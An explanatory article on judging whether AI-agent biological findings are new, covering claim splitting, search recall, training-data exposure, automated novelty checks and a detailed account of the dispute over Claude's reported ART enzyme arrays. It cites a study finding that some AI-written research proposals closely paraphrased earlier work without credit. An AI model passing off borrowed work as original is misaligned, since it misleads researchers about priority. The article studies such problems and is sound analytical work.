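# How to check whether a biological finding reported by AI agents is new

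## What it means for an AI-reported finding to be new

An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps, runs code, searches and uses other tools with little human input. Biologists now give agents a research question and data sets too large for anyone to read through, such as genome sequences, measurements of gene activity in thousands of tissue samples, and catalogues of proteins. The agent writes and runs a program to clean the data, inspects the output, picks a statistical test, fixes its own errors and looks up papers on whatever stands out, often repeating these steps many times. It then writes up a finding, usually with figures and code attached.

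King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls a system of this kind an agentic scientific system and distinguishes it from a self-driving laboratory, which selects and carries out physical experiments. A computational agent can therefore produce a complete finding before anyone does a lab experiment, and it can produce many of them. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a run at the AI company Anthropic that started from one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, lasted 21.5 hours without human input, and produced 19 reports for people to review.

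Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that, in that run, the company's model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had already found the same pattern.

### Four questions inside one word

"Discovery" runs together at least four questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

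*Is the finding true?* An agent that tests 20,000 genes against a disease at the usual 5% threshold will get about 1,000 hits by chance even if none of the genes matters. King points out that a machine can try millions of variables and subgroups, so a reader has to weigh the whole search, not only the reported analysis. Establishing whether a finding is true takes further experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. People may well argue about who found something first before anyone knows whether it is real.

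*Is it absent from the public record?* Prior work is any earlier record of the same result. Public prior work includes papers, preprints (papers posted before peer review), theses, patents and database entries. In a novelty check, a person or program compares the reported finding with prior work.

Someone may already have made the finding privately, since laboratories often leave results unpublished for months or years. Dated notebooks and unpublished drafts also count as prior work, but no search engine covers them.

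*Did the system reach the finding without exposure?* Exposure means that the result, or strong hints of it, appeared in the system's training text, conversations, files, prompts or search results. Papers on AI benchmarks call this contamination or leakage.

Suppose an agent compares the genomes of 5,000 people who have a kidney disease with those of 5,000 people who do not, and reports that damaged copies of a certain gene raise the risk. Whether this finding is new depends on which of the following histories it has.

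| What had happened | True? | Absent from the public record? | Nobody had it privately? | Reached without exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had seen the link, and later studies confirm it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 2011 thesis reported the link, but the agent never had access to it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory abroad has the link in its notebooks and has told no one | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
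| The same laboratory had pasted its draft paper into a chat that later became training text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Technicians ran the patients' samples and the healthy samples on different machines, and the machines caused the difference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small 2008 study reported the link in error, and its abstract was in the training text | No | No | Yes | No |

The report could read the same in all six cases. The pasted draft is the hardest case for a checker because a literature search finds no earlier report and later experiments confirm the gene, yet the agent has only repeated what a person typed. The finding from the mismatched machines is worthless even though it passes every test of novelty.

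Some findings can't be classified simply as new or not new. King recounts how Don Swanson, in 1986, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through evidence about blood viscosity. The evidence for each half of the link was already in print, but no publication had directly connected the oil with the syndrome. An agent that had read both halves would have seen hints of the answer but not the answer itself, so exposure is a matter of degree. A checker has to specify the exact claim before asking whether anyone made it earlier.

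### New to whom

People who call a result new may mean that it is new to the AI system, to its operators, to the literature, or to everyone.

A result is new to the AI system if the system had no exposure to it. It is new to the operators if the people who ran the system had not come across it, which is easy to establish but mostly reflects what those people had read. It is new to the literature if no public record of it exists, and new to everyone if nobody had reached it before, publicly or privately.

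A result that is new to everyone is also new in every weaker sense, but a result that is new in one weaker sense may not be new to everyone, or even new in the other weaker senses. For example, operators who already know an answer can withhold it from an agent to test whether the agent finds it. If the agent succeeds, the result is new to the system but not to the operators. Conversely, a result can surprise the operators even though it was in the model's training text.

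Rediscovery is reaching a result that someone else had already reached, whether or not the finder knew of it. It need not involve copying. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the Imperial College London scientists José Penadés and Tiago Costa had worked out how certain virus-hijacking pieces of DNA spread between bacteria before Google's AI Co-Scientist proposed the same answer as a hypothesis. The answer was at most new to the agent. The scientists kept priority, which is the standing of having found or reported a result first. One group may find a result first while another reports it first, and the two will tend to disagree about which counts.

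### Why an empty search is weak evidence

A finding is not new to the public record if even one earlier paper makes the same claim. A search that finds no such paper makes it more likely that the finding is new, but doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on the search's recall, which is the share of the relevant prior work that it finds.

The size of the shift is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that an earlier public record exists, and let *r* be the chance that the search would catch it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that a record exists all the same is

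*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

If there is an even chance that someone has already made the finding (*p* = 0.5) and the search catches 80% of earlier reports (*r* = 0.8), a search that turns up nothing lowers that probability to one in six. If the search catches only half, the probability falls to one in three. A second search helps less when both tools index the same journals, because they tend to miss the same reports. A literature search can't find results in private notebooks, so *r* is zero for them, and the probability that someone made the finding without publishing it stays at *p*.

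Recall is also hard to know, particularly when the agent does its own searching. Luebbert and colleagues asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve sequence data from the NCBI Virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to produce a reliable data set. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team added a dedicated retrieval tool, so the records were in the database and the agents had been failing to retrieve them. Fetching records to a specification is probably easier than recognising an old claim in unfamiliar wording.

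Most automated research systems check for novelty. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The system searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and a language model judges whether any result is too similar to the system's own work. An agent's claim that no prior work exists may be based only on a check like this. The language model's judgment is also unreliable, and human experts often disagree about what novelty is when they rate whole research proposals.

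A match also needs careful reading, because two papers can name the same gene and disease but make different claims about them. A person can read the earlier paper and decide whether it makes the same claim, but only if the search finds it.

### What the system could have seen

Exposure can happen during training or while the agent is working, and the evidence differs between the two.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text went into its training data. The model cannot have learned a result in training if the result first appeared, in any form, after that date. A journal publication date after the cutoff is not enough to show this, because scientists give talks, post preprints and deposit sequences in databases well before a journal prints the paper.

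If an agent can look up papers or databases while it works, which is called run-time search, its training cutoff is largely irrelevant. An agent with a web browser can read a paper published that morning. The operators' prompts and files can also contain the answer, sometimes without the operators noticing.

The main evidence for this second route is the transcript, the saved record of what an agent read, wrote and ran. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect that journals may ask for full agent traces, including reasoning logs, code and tool use. There is some evidence that such records help with checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system built for scientists to steer and inspect. Its developers planted errors in the system's traces and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor's F1 score, which falls with both missed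 errors and false alarms, was 96.5%. Human reviewers who could use an auditing agent reported problems matching the planted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code.

Those mistakes were planted, though, and a leaked answer is harder to spot if the model learned it in training. A transcript records which papers the agent opened and at which step, but not what the model learned before the run. A clean transcript therefore rules out a leak during the run but not one from training.

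King distinguishes retrospective reconstruction from prospective discovery. In a retrospective exercise, the system arrives at something people already know. BACON, an early program, derived forms of well-known scientific laws from numerical data. Such success is some evidence of competence, but King does not accept it as evidence of creativity, because the answer may have been in the training data, the literature or the design of the test. Restricting the system to knowledge from before a set date makes the test stronger, although hints can still leak through. King gives the most weight to prospective work on an unresolved problem. In such work, researchers record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result, and an independent experiment or proof follows.

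A record like that would prevent most disputes over exposure. Its weakness is the word "unresolved", because a problem can look open in the published literature when a laboratory already has the answer in an unpublished draft.

### Whether an agent can be the discoverer

Even if a finding passes on all four counts, there is still a dispute over whether the agent discovered it or the people who built and ran the agent did.

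Some philosophers tie discovery to what the discoverer understands. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini has argued that a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field, and that AI systems lack this competence. The view fits some cases well. Few people would say that the farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 made a scientific discovery.

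In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman define a discoverer as whoever, or whatever, reveals or bridges a gap in existing knowledge. They argue that competence usually accompanies discovery but isn't essential to it. For example, in 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a regular blip in a radio telescope's chart. She could not explain it and did not know whether it mattered, but it came from the first known pulsar, and hardly anyone doubts that she discovered it. Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a system in which a language model wrote programs for packing items, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. The system found a packing rule that nobody had considered, and they credit it with the discovery.

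Duede and Friedman also discuss an objection they have heard from working scientists, that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to the scientific community and software has no such standing. They grant that present systems will typically fail this test, but they regard it as a social convention that may not last. They do not propose giving AI systems prizes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, contains a related complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, while microscopes and supercomputers count only as tools.

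The stronger part of Duede and Friedman's reply is that the system worked out the packing rule, whereas an instrument only speeds up or extends a method that people already have. They also argue that the humans behind the rule could not have found it alone. That seems insufficient, because astronomers could not have found pulsars without a radio telescope, and nobody credits the telescope. How much of the working-out an agent did can be investigated, and King lists what to look for: who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, chose the analysis and interpreted the result.

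None of this changes how to check for novelty. Under the gap account, an agent or person who repeats a published result has not bridged a gap, however difficult the work was. If another laboratory already had the result but had not published it, whether the finding is new depends on whose knowledge had the gap. Duede and Friedman allow that what counts as a gap depends partly on the purpose of asking.

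## The dispute over Claude's reverse transcriptase arrays

Anthropic's announcement of 23 September 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. A Copenhagen biologist said that his team already had the finding, but he had not published it, so he and the company could both be right.

### Reverse transcriptases, phages and repeat arrays

Cells keep their genes in DNA and copy the ones they need into RNA, a related molecule that either carries the instructions for a protein or has its own function. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that does the reverse, making DNA from an RNA template. Laboratories have used these enzymes for decades to copy RNA into DNA, which is easier to store and sequence, and some newer gene-editing methods use them to write changes into a cell's genome.

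Bacteria have reverse transcriptases too, and often use them to defend against viruses. Anthropic's announcement came with a paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They note that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work alongside a partner protein and non-coding RNA (RNA that does not carry instructions for a protein), and that the DNA for all three sits in one place in the genome. When the same neighbours repeatedly appear together in different genomes, biologists suspect that they form one system.

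The disputed system comes from jumbo phages, which are phages (viruses that infect bacteria) with unusually large genomes, more than 200,000 DNA letters long. Many of their genes have no known function.

A repeat array is a run of DNA in which the same sequence recurs at regular intervals. The best-known example is CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune system. In a CRISPR array, the repeats separate short pieces of DNA that mostly come from past viral attackers. The bacterium copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into short guides. Each guide leads a protein to matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Researchers can aim the protein at a different target by changing the guide, which is what made CRISPR useful for gene editing.

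MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* (2025) describes a system called TIGR in which, as in CRISPR, RNA from an array directs proteins to chosen sites on DNA. So a biologist who sees a repeat array beside an enzyme has a good reason to investigate. But genomes contain repeats for many reasons, and a CRISPR-like layout does not show that a system works like CRISPR.

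### How the agents searched

*Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) was among the news reports on the company's laboratory when its existence became public on 18 September. Anthropic announced the laboratory's first result five days later. The company had formed the group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up a familiar kind of discovery, in which a scientist notices something odd in nature that later becomes a tool. One of its examples was Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. The enzyme became the basis of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA.

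Yoon and colleagues expected agents to help find oddities in large sequence databases. Biologists usually search these databases with a pipeline, a fixed series of programs that fetches relatives of a known system's parts and sorts them by features the researchers chose in advance. A pipeline misses any oddity that nobody thought to list. A human expert can spot one but cannot read billions of sequences, and the databases double in size every four years. The team picked reverse transcriptases to test whether a language model would notice unlisted oddities while it read the data.

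They gave Claude one research brief, which was to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in the database of protein clusters, groups of similar proteins that are each treated as one entry. According to Constantin's account, which uses figures from the paper, the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. One agent planned and did each task while another reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks during the run. The run took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each session averaged about 227,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

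The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They looked for genes that might work with these enzymes, sorted those genes into 3,564 candidate partner families, and scored the families. They had filed their 19 reports by the end of the run.

An agent found the disputed system during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The database lists proteins, and the repeats do not code for any, so a search confined to the database could have found the enzyme and its partner but not the array. Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts, along with signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, as evidence that the agent recognised the repeats from the sequence itself.

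After counting the repeats, the agent checked whether its finding was new by comparing them with known systems and searching published papers. It then submitted its report. The comparison could find a system that biologists had already named and catalogued, and the search could find one described in a paper, but neither could find one described only in an unpublished draft.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The company wrote that earlier studies had identified the underlying reverse transcriptase, but that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" two features around it, the array and an accessory protein of unknown function. TechCrunch reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar".

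The claim to check is therefore the fairly narrow one that this enzyme, this partner gene and this array occur together as one system. An earlier paper on the enzyme alone, or on a similar system with different parts, would not describe the same finding.

### What the laboratory work showed

Human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, so the repeats are not just inert DNA near an enzyme. According to Constantin, an array holds between 3 and 21 copies of a short repeat, and none has the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays. Those genes encode the proteins that use CRISPR's guides. If ART uses guides, some other protein must use them.

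A second piece of evidence came from data that other researchers had published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*. Fifteen minutes after infection, the array's RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA, which looks high for the amount of DNA involved. Yoon and colleagues report that each unit in the array is about 200 letters long. If each unit contains one copy of the repeat, an array of 21 copies is about 4,200 letters long, or at most about 2% of a jumbo phage's genome. The amount of RNA suggests that the phage uses the array early in an infection, but it does not show what the array is for, because phages make some RNAs in much larger amounts than others.

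Nobody yet knows what the system does for the phage. The experiments did not show that the reverse transcriptase is active, or that it works on the array's RNAs. Yoon and colleagues say the evidence suggests a reverse transcriptase "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the results also fit other explanations. The enzyme might use the RNAs as templates and copy them into DNA, or the RNAs might do something that doesn't involve the enzyme.

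Anthropic bases its case for ART's importance on the system's resemblance to others. The company said that only a handful of other systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them are programmable and can cut, copy or paste DNA. This resemblance makes ART worth studying, but it is weak evidence about what ART does. A handful of examples is a small sample, and biologists may know those systems well because they turned out to be useful.

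Outside scientists mostly took a similar view of the biology. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute who reviewed the paper, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) lists the experiments still to be done to find out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the parts work together. Amodei himself wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear.

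### What Mestre says his team had found

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had first come across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had been studying them ever since. They called the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had not published the work. His claim appeared on 27 September in a New York Times report by Carl Zimmer, which The Irish Times republished the next day as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

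Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known, so Mestre's priority depends on when his team recognised the repeats around it. He told the Times, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", which puts the observation no later than September 2025, a year before Anthropic's announcement. Some coverage merges this date with the earlier one for the enzyme. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), for example, refers to researchers who say they have studied "those same structures" since 2022. The team may have seen the repeats that early, but Mestre's statement to the Times does not establish that.

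Mestre told CNN that his team's finding and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*). He was more specific in an interview with the Anadolu news agency, which Sabah published on 16 October as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), saying that the two shared the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. If his drafts describe the enzyme, the partner gene and the array together, his team already had everything Anthropic reported as new. If they describe only the enzyme and the repeats, his team had most of it, and the partner gene would be Anthropic's addition.

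Researchers outside Copenhagen may also have known about the arrays. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant that several laboratories had noticed the arrays, which would seriously weaken the claim that Claude saw them first. He may also have meant only that people in the field knew of the enzymes, which Anthropic does not dispute.

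Mestre had also used Claude heavily in this research. His team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and he kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He told Anadolu that he had discussed unpublished work with Claude, and that extensions gave it access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the team's projects on Google Drive. The material he says he shared was detailed and covered the system in question.

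Mestre suspected that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions of its models, but he did not say he could prove it. Sabah's headline mentions a "stolen" discovery, but in the interview Mestre said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished research. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that he nonetheless decided to stop using Claude.

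The close match is good evidence that the two groups found the same thing, but much weaker evidence that one finding came from the other. The viruses' DNA was in databases, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and other researchers had published the *Staphylococcus* phage data. Two groups that independently examined the DNA around the same enzyme would probably report the same genes in the same viruses. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be stronger evidence that one group drew on the other's work, because independent work is unlikely to reproduce it.

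### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied in a statement that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also denied training Claude on "any user transcripts" and said that its molecular biologists had no access to them.

The sentence about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, who agrees that his team had not published. It supports the claim that ART was new to the literature, but it doesn't settle whether Mestre's team found ART first. A company that has not seen the team's drafts has little basis for judging that.

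The sentence about training contradicts Mestre's suspicion. If it is true, the model could not have learned about the arrays from his conversations, the most direct way his work could have influenced Claude's report. The sentence about the biology team rules out another possibility, that a scientist at Anthropic read a user's chats and wrote the research brief with the answer in mind. Outsiders have to take both statements on trust for now because Anthropic does not publish its training data, but that is no reason to think they are false. A flat denial is also easier to disprove than a vague one, and Anthropic would face serious consequences if someone found user conversations in the training data.

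The statement doesn't make clear whether "user transcripts" includes the contents of files that Claude opened in a user's Google Drive or Slack. It also doesn't cover hints that could have reached the model through public text, such as the abstract of a conference talk. Mestre has not said that such a text exists, but Shipman's remark is a reason to ask whether one does.

For its report of 8 October, CNN emailed Anthropic for comment and did not get a response. Anthropic's paper appeared on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, on 11 October. When Mestre spoke to Anadolu a few days later, his team's findings were still unpublished, so other scientists could read Anthropic's paper but had only his description of his own work. The version of Anthropic's announcement last modified on 28 October still opens by crediting Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

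In the same interview, Mestre proposed ways for AI companies to keep unpublished research out of training. He wants them to set clear policies on how long they keep data, and to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings. He also wants them to keep the data a model handles while answering separate from the data used to train it, and to give researchers auditable control over which connected services an agent can reach. These measures would protect researchers and make disputes like this one easier to settle, since a researcher could show which files an agent had opened and whether the company was allowed to train on them.

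### How much the agents did on their own

Mestre also objects to the word "autonomous". He told Anadolu that the agents worked on a narrow biological problem with a data set that experts had computed beforehand. He would call the result AI-assisted scientific work even if Claude had reached it entirely independently of his own work.

Both sides can find some support in the numbers. The brief asked only for reverse transcriptases, an expert human choice that cut the database's 1.9 billion clusters to about 200,000, or about one in 9,500. The agents then narrowed those clusters to 19 reports, a reduction of about the same size. As far as Anthropic's account goes, the brief did not point them to jumbo phages or tell them to look for repeats, and the agent that noticed the array was following up something that was not one of the original tasks.

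Anthropic has described the human contribution in different ways. The company said in its announcement that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to Yoon and colleagues, the search ran without human intervention and ended when the agents delivered their reports. In the analysis that followed, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The paper's account is the most useful because it separates noticing the array, which the agent did alone, from working out what it was, which people directed.

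News organisations also differed over how much credit to give Claude. Reuters titled its report *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), while Anthropic credited Claude with making the discovery in its own headline. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin praised such AI systems for "grunt work" done under expert direction, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Lucas Harrington, another biologist, objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

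Finkelstein's point about the authors is weaker than it seems. Senior biologists certainly shaped the brief and the later analysis, but no human took part in the run in which an agent noticed the repeats. The biologists' expertise does not explain how the agent noticed them unless the brief, or the agents' instructions or tools, contained hints about arrays. The full set of prompts would show whether they did.

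### Where the four questions stand

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to ART, on the evidence that was public by late October 2026.

| Question | Established | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the finding true? | The arrays exist in phage DNA and produce distinct short RNAs | Whether a pattern with no known function should count as a discovery | Whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs, and what the system does |
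| Was it absent from the public record? | Earlier studies had identified the enzyme; Anthropic says it knows of no published description of ART | Whether "many of us know about these systems" refers to the arrays or only to the enzymes | Whether an overlooked thesis, talk or database entry describes the array |
| Had nobody found it privately? | Mestre has said publicly that his team knew of the repeats more than a year before the announcement | Who has priority, if his account is right: the team that found the system first or the one that reported it first | What his dated drafts contain, and whether they include the partner gene |
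| Did Claude reach it without exposure? | The agent searched the literature before filing its report | Whether Mestre's conversations with Claude entered its training: he suspects so, and Anthropic denies it | Whether hints reached the model through other text, or through the prompts |

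## Searching the literature for the same claim

An overlooked paper or thesis may already have described ART's repeat array. A literature search can provide evidence for or against this if the searcher knows exactly which claim to look for. The searcher splits the agent's report into single claims, writes queries for each one, retrieves papers, compares them with the claim, and labels the claim as known, partly known or not found. Automated checks work similarly, although many judge the report as a whole instead of splitting it.

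### Splitting the report into claims

Most reports mix old claims with new ones, as Anthropic's report on ART did. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* argues for judging claims one at a time because few papers, even among admired ones, make only new contributions.

A biological claim usually has five parts: an entity such as a gene, a relation, a direction, an organism or tissue, and a condition. Suppose an agent analyses gene-activity data from rats. It reports that a gene called *Havcr1* becomes more active in the kidney after a temporary loss of blood supply, and that the rise comes earlier in females than in males. The report contains two claims, and the one about the rise itself breaks down like this:

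| Part | In the agent's report | Other wordings to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | *Havcr1* | KIM-1, kidney injury molecule 1, TIM-1, hepatitis A virus cellular receptor 1 |
| Relation | Gene activity changes | Expression, mRNA, transcript, protein level |
| Direction | Rises | Increased, induced, up-regulated |
| Organism and tissue | Rat kidney | Renal cortex, proximal tubule, tubular epithelium |
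| Condition | After a temporary loss of blood supply | Ischaemia, ischemia, post-ischemic, reperfusion |

If any part of the claim changes, it is a different claim. A paper on *Havcr1* in the rat liver, or in kidneys damaged by a drug, does not report this finding.

If the step that splits a text into claims misses one, nobody will search for it. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* introduces ClaimNov, an automated check that uses a language model to extract one to four claims from a research proposal and sort them into problems, methods, resources and results. Among 42 proposals in which a reviewer had disputed the novelty of a result, ClaimNov extracted a result claim from only 35. People also find the task hard, and annotators who split the same abstracts into claims produced lists that agreed with an F1 score of only 0.54.

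### Writing the queries

*Havcr1* has several names because researchers in different fields came across it separately. Virologists knew its protein as a receptor for the hepatitis A virus, kidney researchers called it KIM-1, and immunologists called it TIM-1. A search for "Havcr1" alone can miss early kidney papers that use only the name KIM-1. Adding "KIM-1" can also return unrelated papers by people named Kim, so the query has to pair it with a word about kidneys. Searchers can find a gene's old symbols and aliases in gene databases.

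A workable query joins the alternatives for each part with OR and joins the parts with AND:

(Havcr1 OR "KIM-1" OR "kidney injury molecule" OR "TIM-1") AND (kidney OR renal) AND (ischemia OR ischaemia OR ischemic OR reperfusion)

The query leaves out the direction of the change and the species because authors describe a rise in too many ways to list, and because a checker would also want to read papers that report a fall, or the same rise in mice.

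In automated systems, a language model writes the search queries. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system for research on brain scans in psychiatry. Its novelty prompt gives the model an idea and the results of its last query. The model then either searches again or declares the idea "novel" or "not novel", within a fixed number of rounds. According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can recall the exact name of a paper or its authors. That will help with well-known work, but it won't help much with an obscure paper that uses an old gene name, which is the kind of prior work a checker is most likely to overlook.

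### Retrieving the papers

Automated checks retrieve papers by keyword, by embedding, or both. Keyword retrieval ranks papers by the words they share with the query. Embedding retrieval converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and fetches the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "loss of blood supply" with "ischaemia", which share no words.

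Keyword search sometimes ranks the right paper higher than embedding search does. In one experiment, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* inserted a contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 new proposals. Keyword search ranked the earlier paper first for 74 proposals and embedding search for 7, probably because the borrowed part was a small share of the text and the embedding mostly reflected the rest. Embedding search did better on 160 proposals based on papers whose novelty a reviewer had disputed. The paper the reviewer had named came first in 37% of embedding rankings and 26% of keyword rankings. It makes sense to run both, and to search for each claim separately so that the rest of the report doesn't obscure it.

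Checks often fail at retrieval. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI, mostly proposals on language processing. The experts found that 24% closely paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it, and the original authors confirmed those verdicts. The share was 36% when cases in which the original authors could not be reached were included. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume copying, which may have made them too suspicious, but lowered the scores when the original authors disagreed.

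Gupta and Pruthi then tested automated detectors. They had a language model rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. When two language models were given a proposal together with its source, each recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source themselves through Semantic Scholar, they caught 51% and 69% of the copies. If they were as accurate on the retrieved papers as on the known sources, their searches found the right paper only about 58% and 77% of the time. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they received. The language models dated from 2024, and newer ones probably write better queries.

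In health research, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested whether Elicit, an AI search tool, could find the studies that belonged in four published reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of them on average, compared with 94.5% for the reviews' own searches. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because studies that neither search found were not counted as missing.

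The reviews included 195 publications in total. Elicit failed to retrieve 91 of these and wrongly screened out another 34 that it did retrieve. Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches, contained 76 of the 91, so most of the retrieval failures came from how Elicit searched and ranked papers rather than from gaps in the index. Elicit also found 11 relevant publications that the original searches had missed. The tests were run in early 2025 with an older language model, so the exact figures are out of date, but they still show how far an automated search can fall short of a careful human one.

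Some results in biology never appear in a title or abstract. A study of gene activity may measure 20,000 genes, discuss a dozen in the text and put the rest in a supplementary spreadsheet. A row in that spreadsheet that shows *Havcr1* activity rising in rat kidneys after a loss of blood supply is an earlier record of that result, even if the researchers never noticed it. A search for the gene's name will probably miss the row. A searcher is more likely to find it by looking for studies of the same tissue under the same condition and opening their data tables.

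### Comparing and labelling

With "KIM-1" in the query, the search can find the 1998 paper in which Takaharu Ichimura and colleagues gave the protein that name and reported that its levels rise sharply in rat kidneys after a loss of blood supply. The entity, relation, direction, tissue and condition all match, so the agent's claim about the rise is known. If no retrieved paper compares males with females, the label for the claim about a difference between the sexes is "not found". That difference may still be new, so the headline of the agent's report should be about it.

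"Partly known" covers the cases in between. If the agent had reported the same rise in pigs, the rat paper would make the claim partly known, because a careful reader would expect the result but not be sure of it. The same label fits when one paper reports the rise in kidney tissue and the agent traces it to a particular cell type. An earlier paper that reports a change in the opposite direction doesn't anticipate the claim, but it needs a separate note because one of the two results may be wrong. The label "not found" is better than "new" because it describes the result of the search.

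ClaimNov grades each comparison from 1, unrelated, to 5, full coverage of the claim. It converts the grade to a number *e* between 0 and 1, sorts the matches from strongest to weakest, and calculates how well prior work covers the claim:

coverage = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Suppose the search returns ten papers, where one states the full claim and the other nine are unrelated. Then *e*₁ is 1, the rest are 0, and coverage is only about 0.5. That is wrong for a novelty check, because one full match is enough to show that the result is already on record. ClaimNov's developers could not find a good cutoff for the score alone, so they pass the matched claims to a stronger language model, which reads them and makes the final decision.

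A language model can also be a poor judge of novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that systems which generate ideas from the literature still rely mostly on a language model or a small human panel to judge those ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by the model GPT-5.5 with questions drawn from published computer science papers. In 50 blind comparisons, two experts rated the published question as less obvious 78% and 56% of the time, while two language models preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% and 52% of the time. The experts said many of the generated questions imitated how papers describe research gaps but were narrow and not very original.

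That experiment asked for a general judgment of originality. Deciding whether a given paper states a given claim is a narrower task, and models did much better at a similar one when Gupta and Pruthi gave them the source. A checker who uses a language model should therefore ask it whether a specific paper states the claim, have it quote the matching sentence, and then read that sentence in the paper.

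### How well automated checks perform

The October 2026 study that introduced ClaimNov also audited seven existing checks, using 1,060 proposals in four sets. Two of the sets were the disputed and spliced proposals described above. For a third, a language model rewrote 100 recent papers as research proposals, each in four disguises. The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose", while the heaviest started from a different problem and gave the method a new name or none. Each check received a disguised proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the source paper. The researchers then removed the source and ran the check again. If the check still rejected the proposal, its rejection probably didn't depend on the source.

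The last set tested whether the check would wrongly flag new ideas as not new. It contained 400 AI-generated ideas that later papers had at least partly carried out. A language model had judged that no earlier paper in the pool anticipated them.

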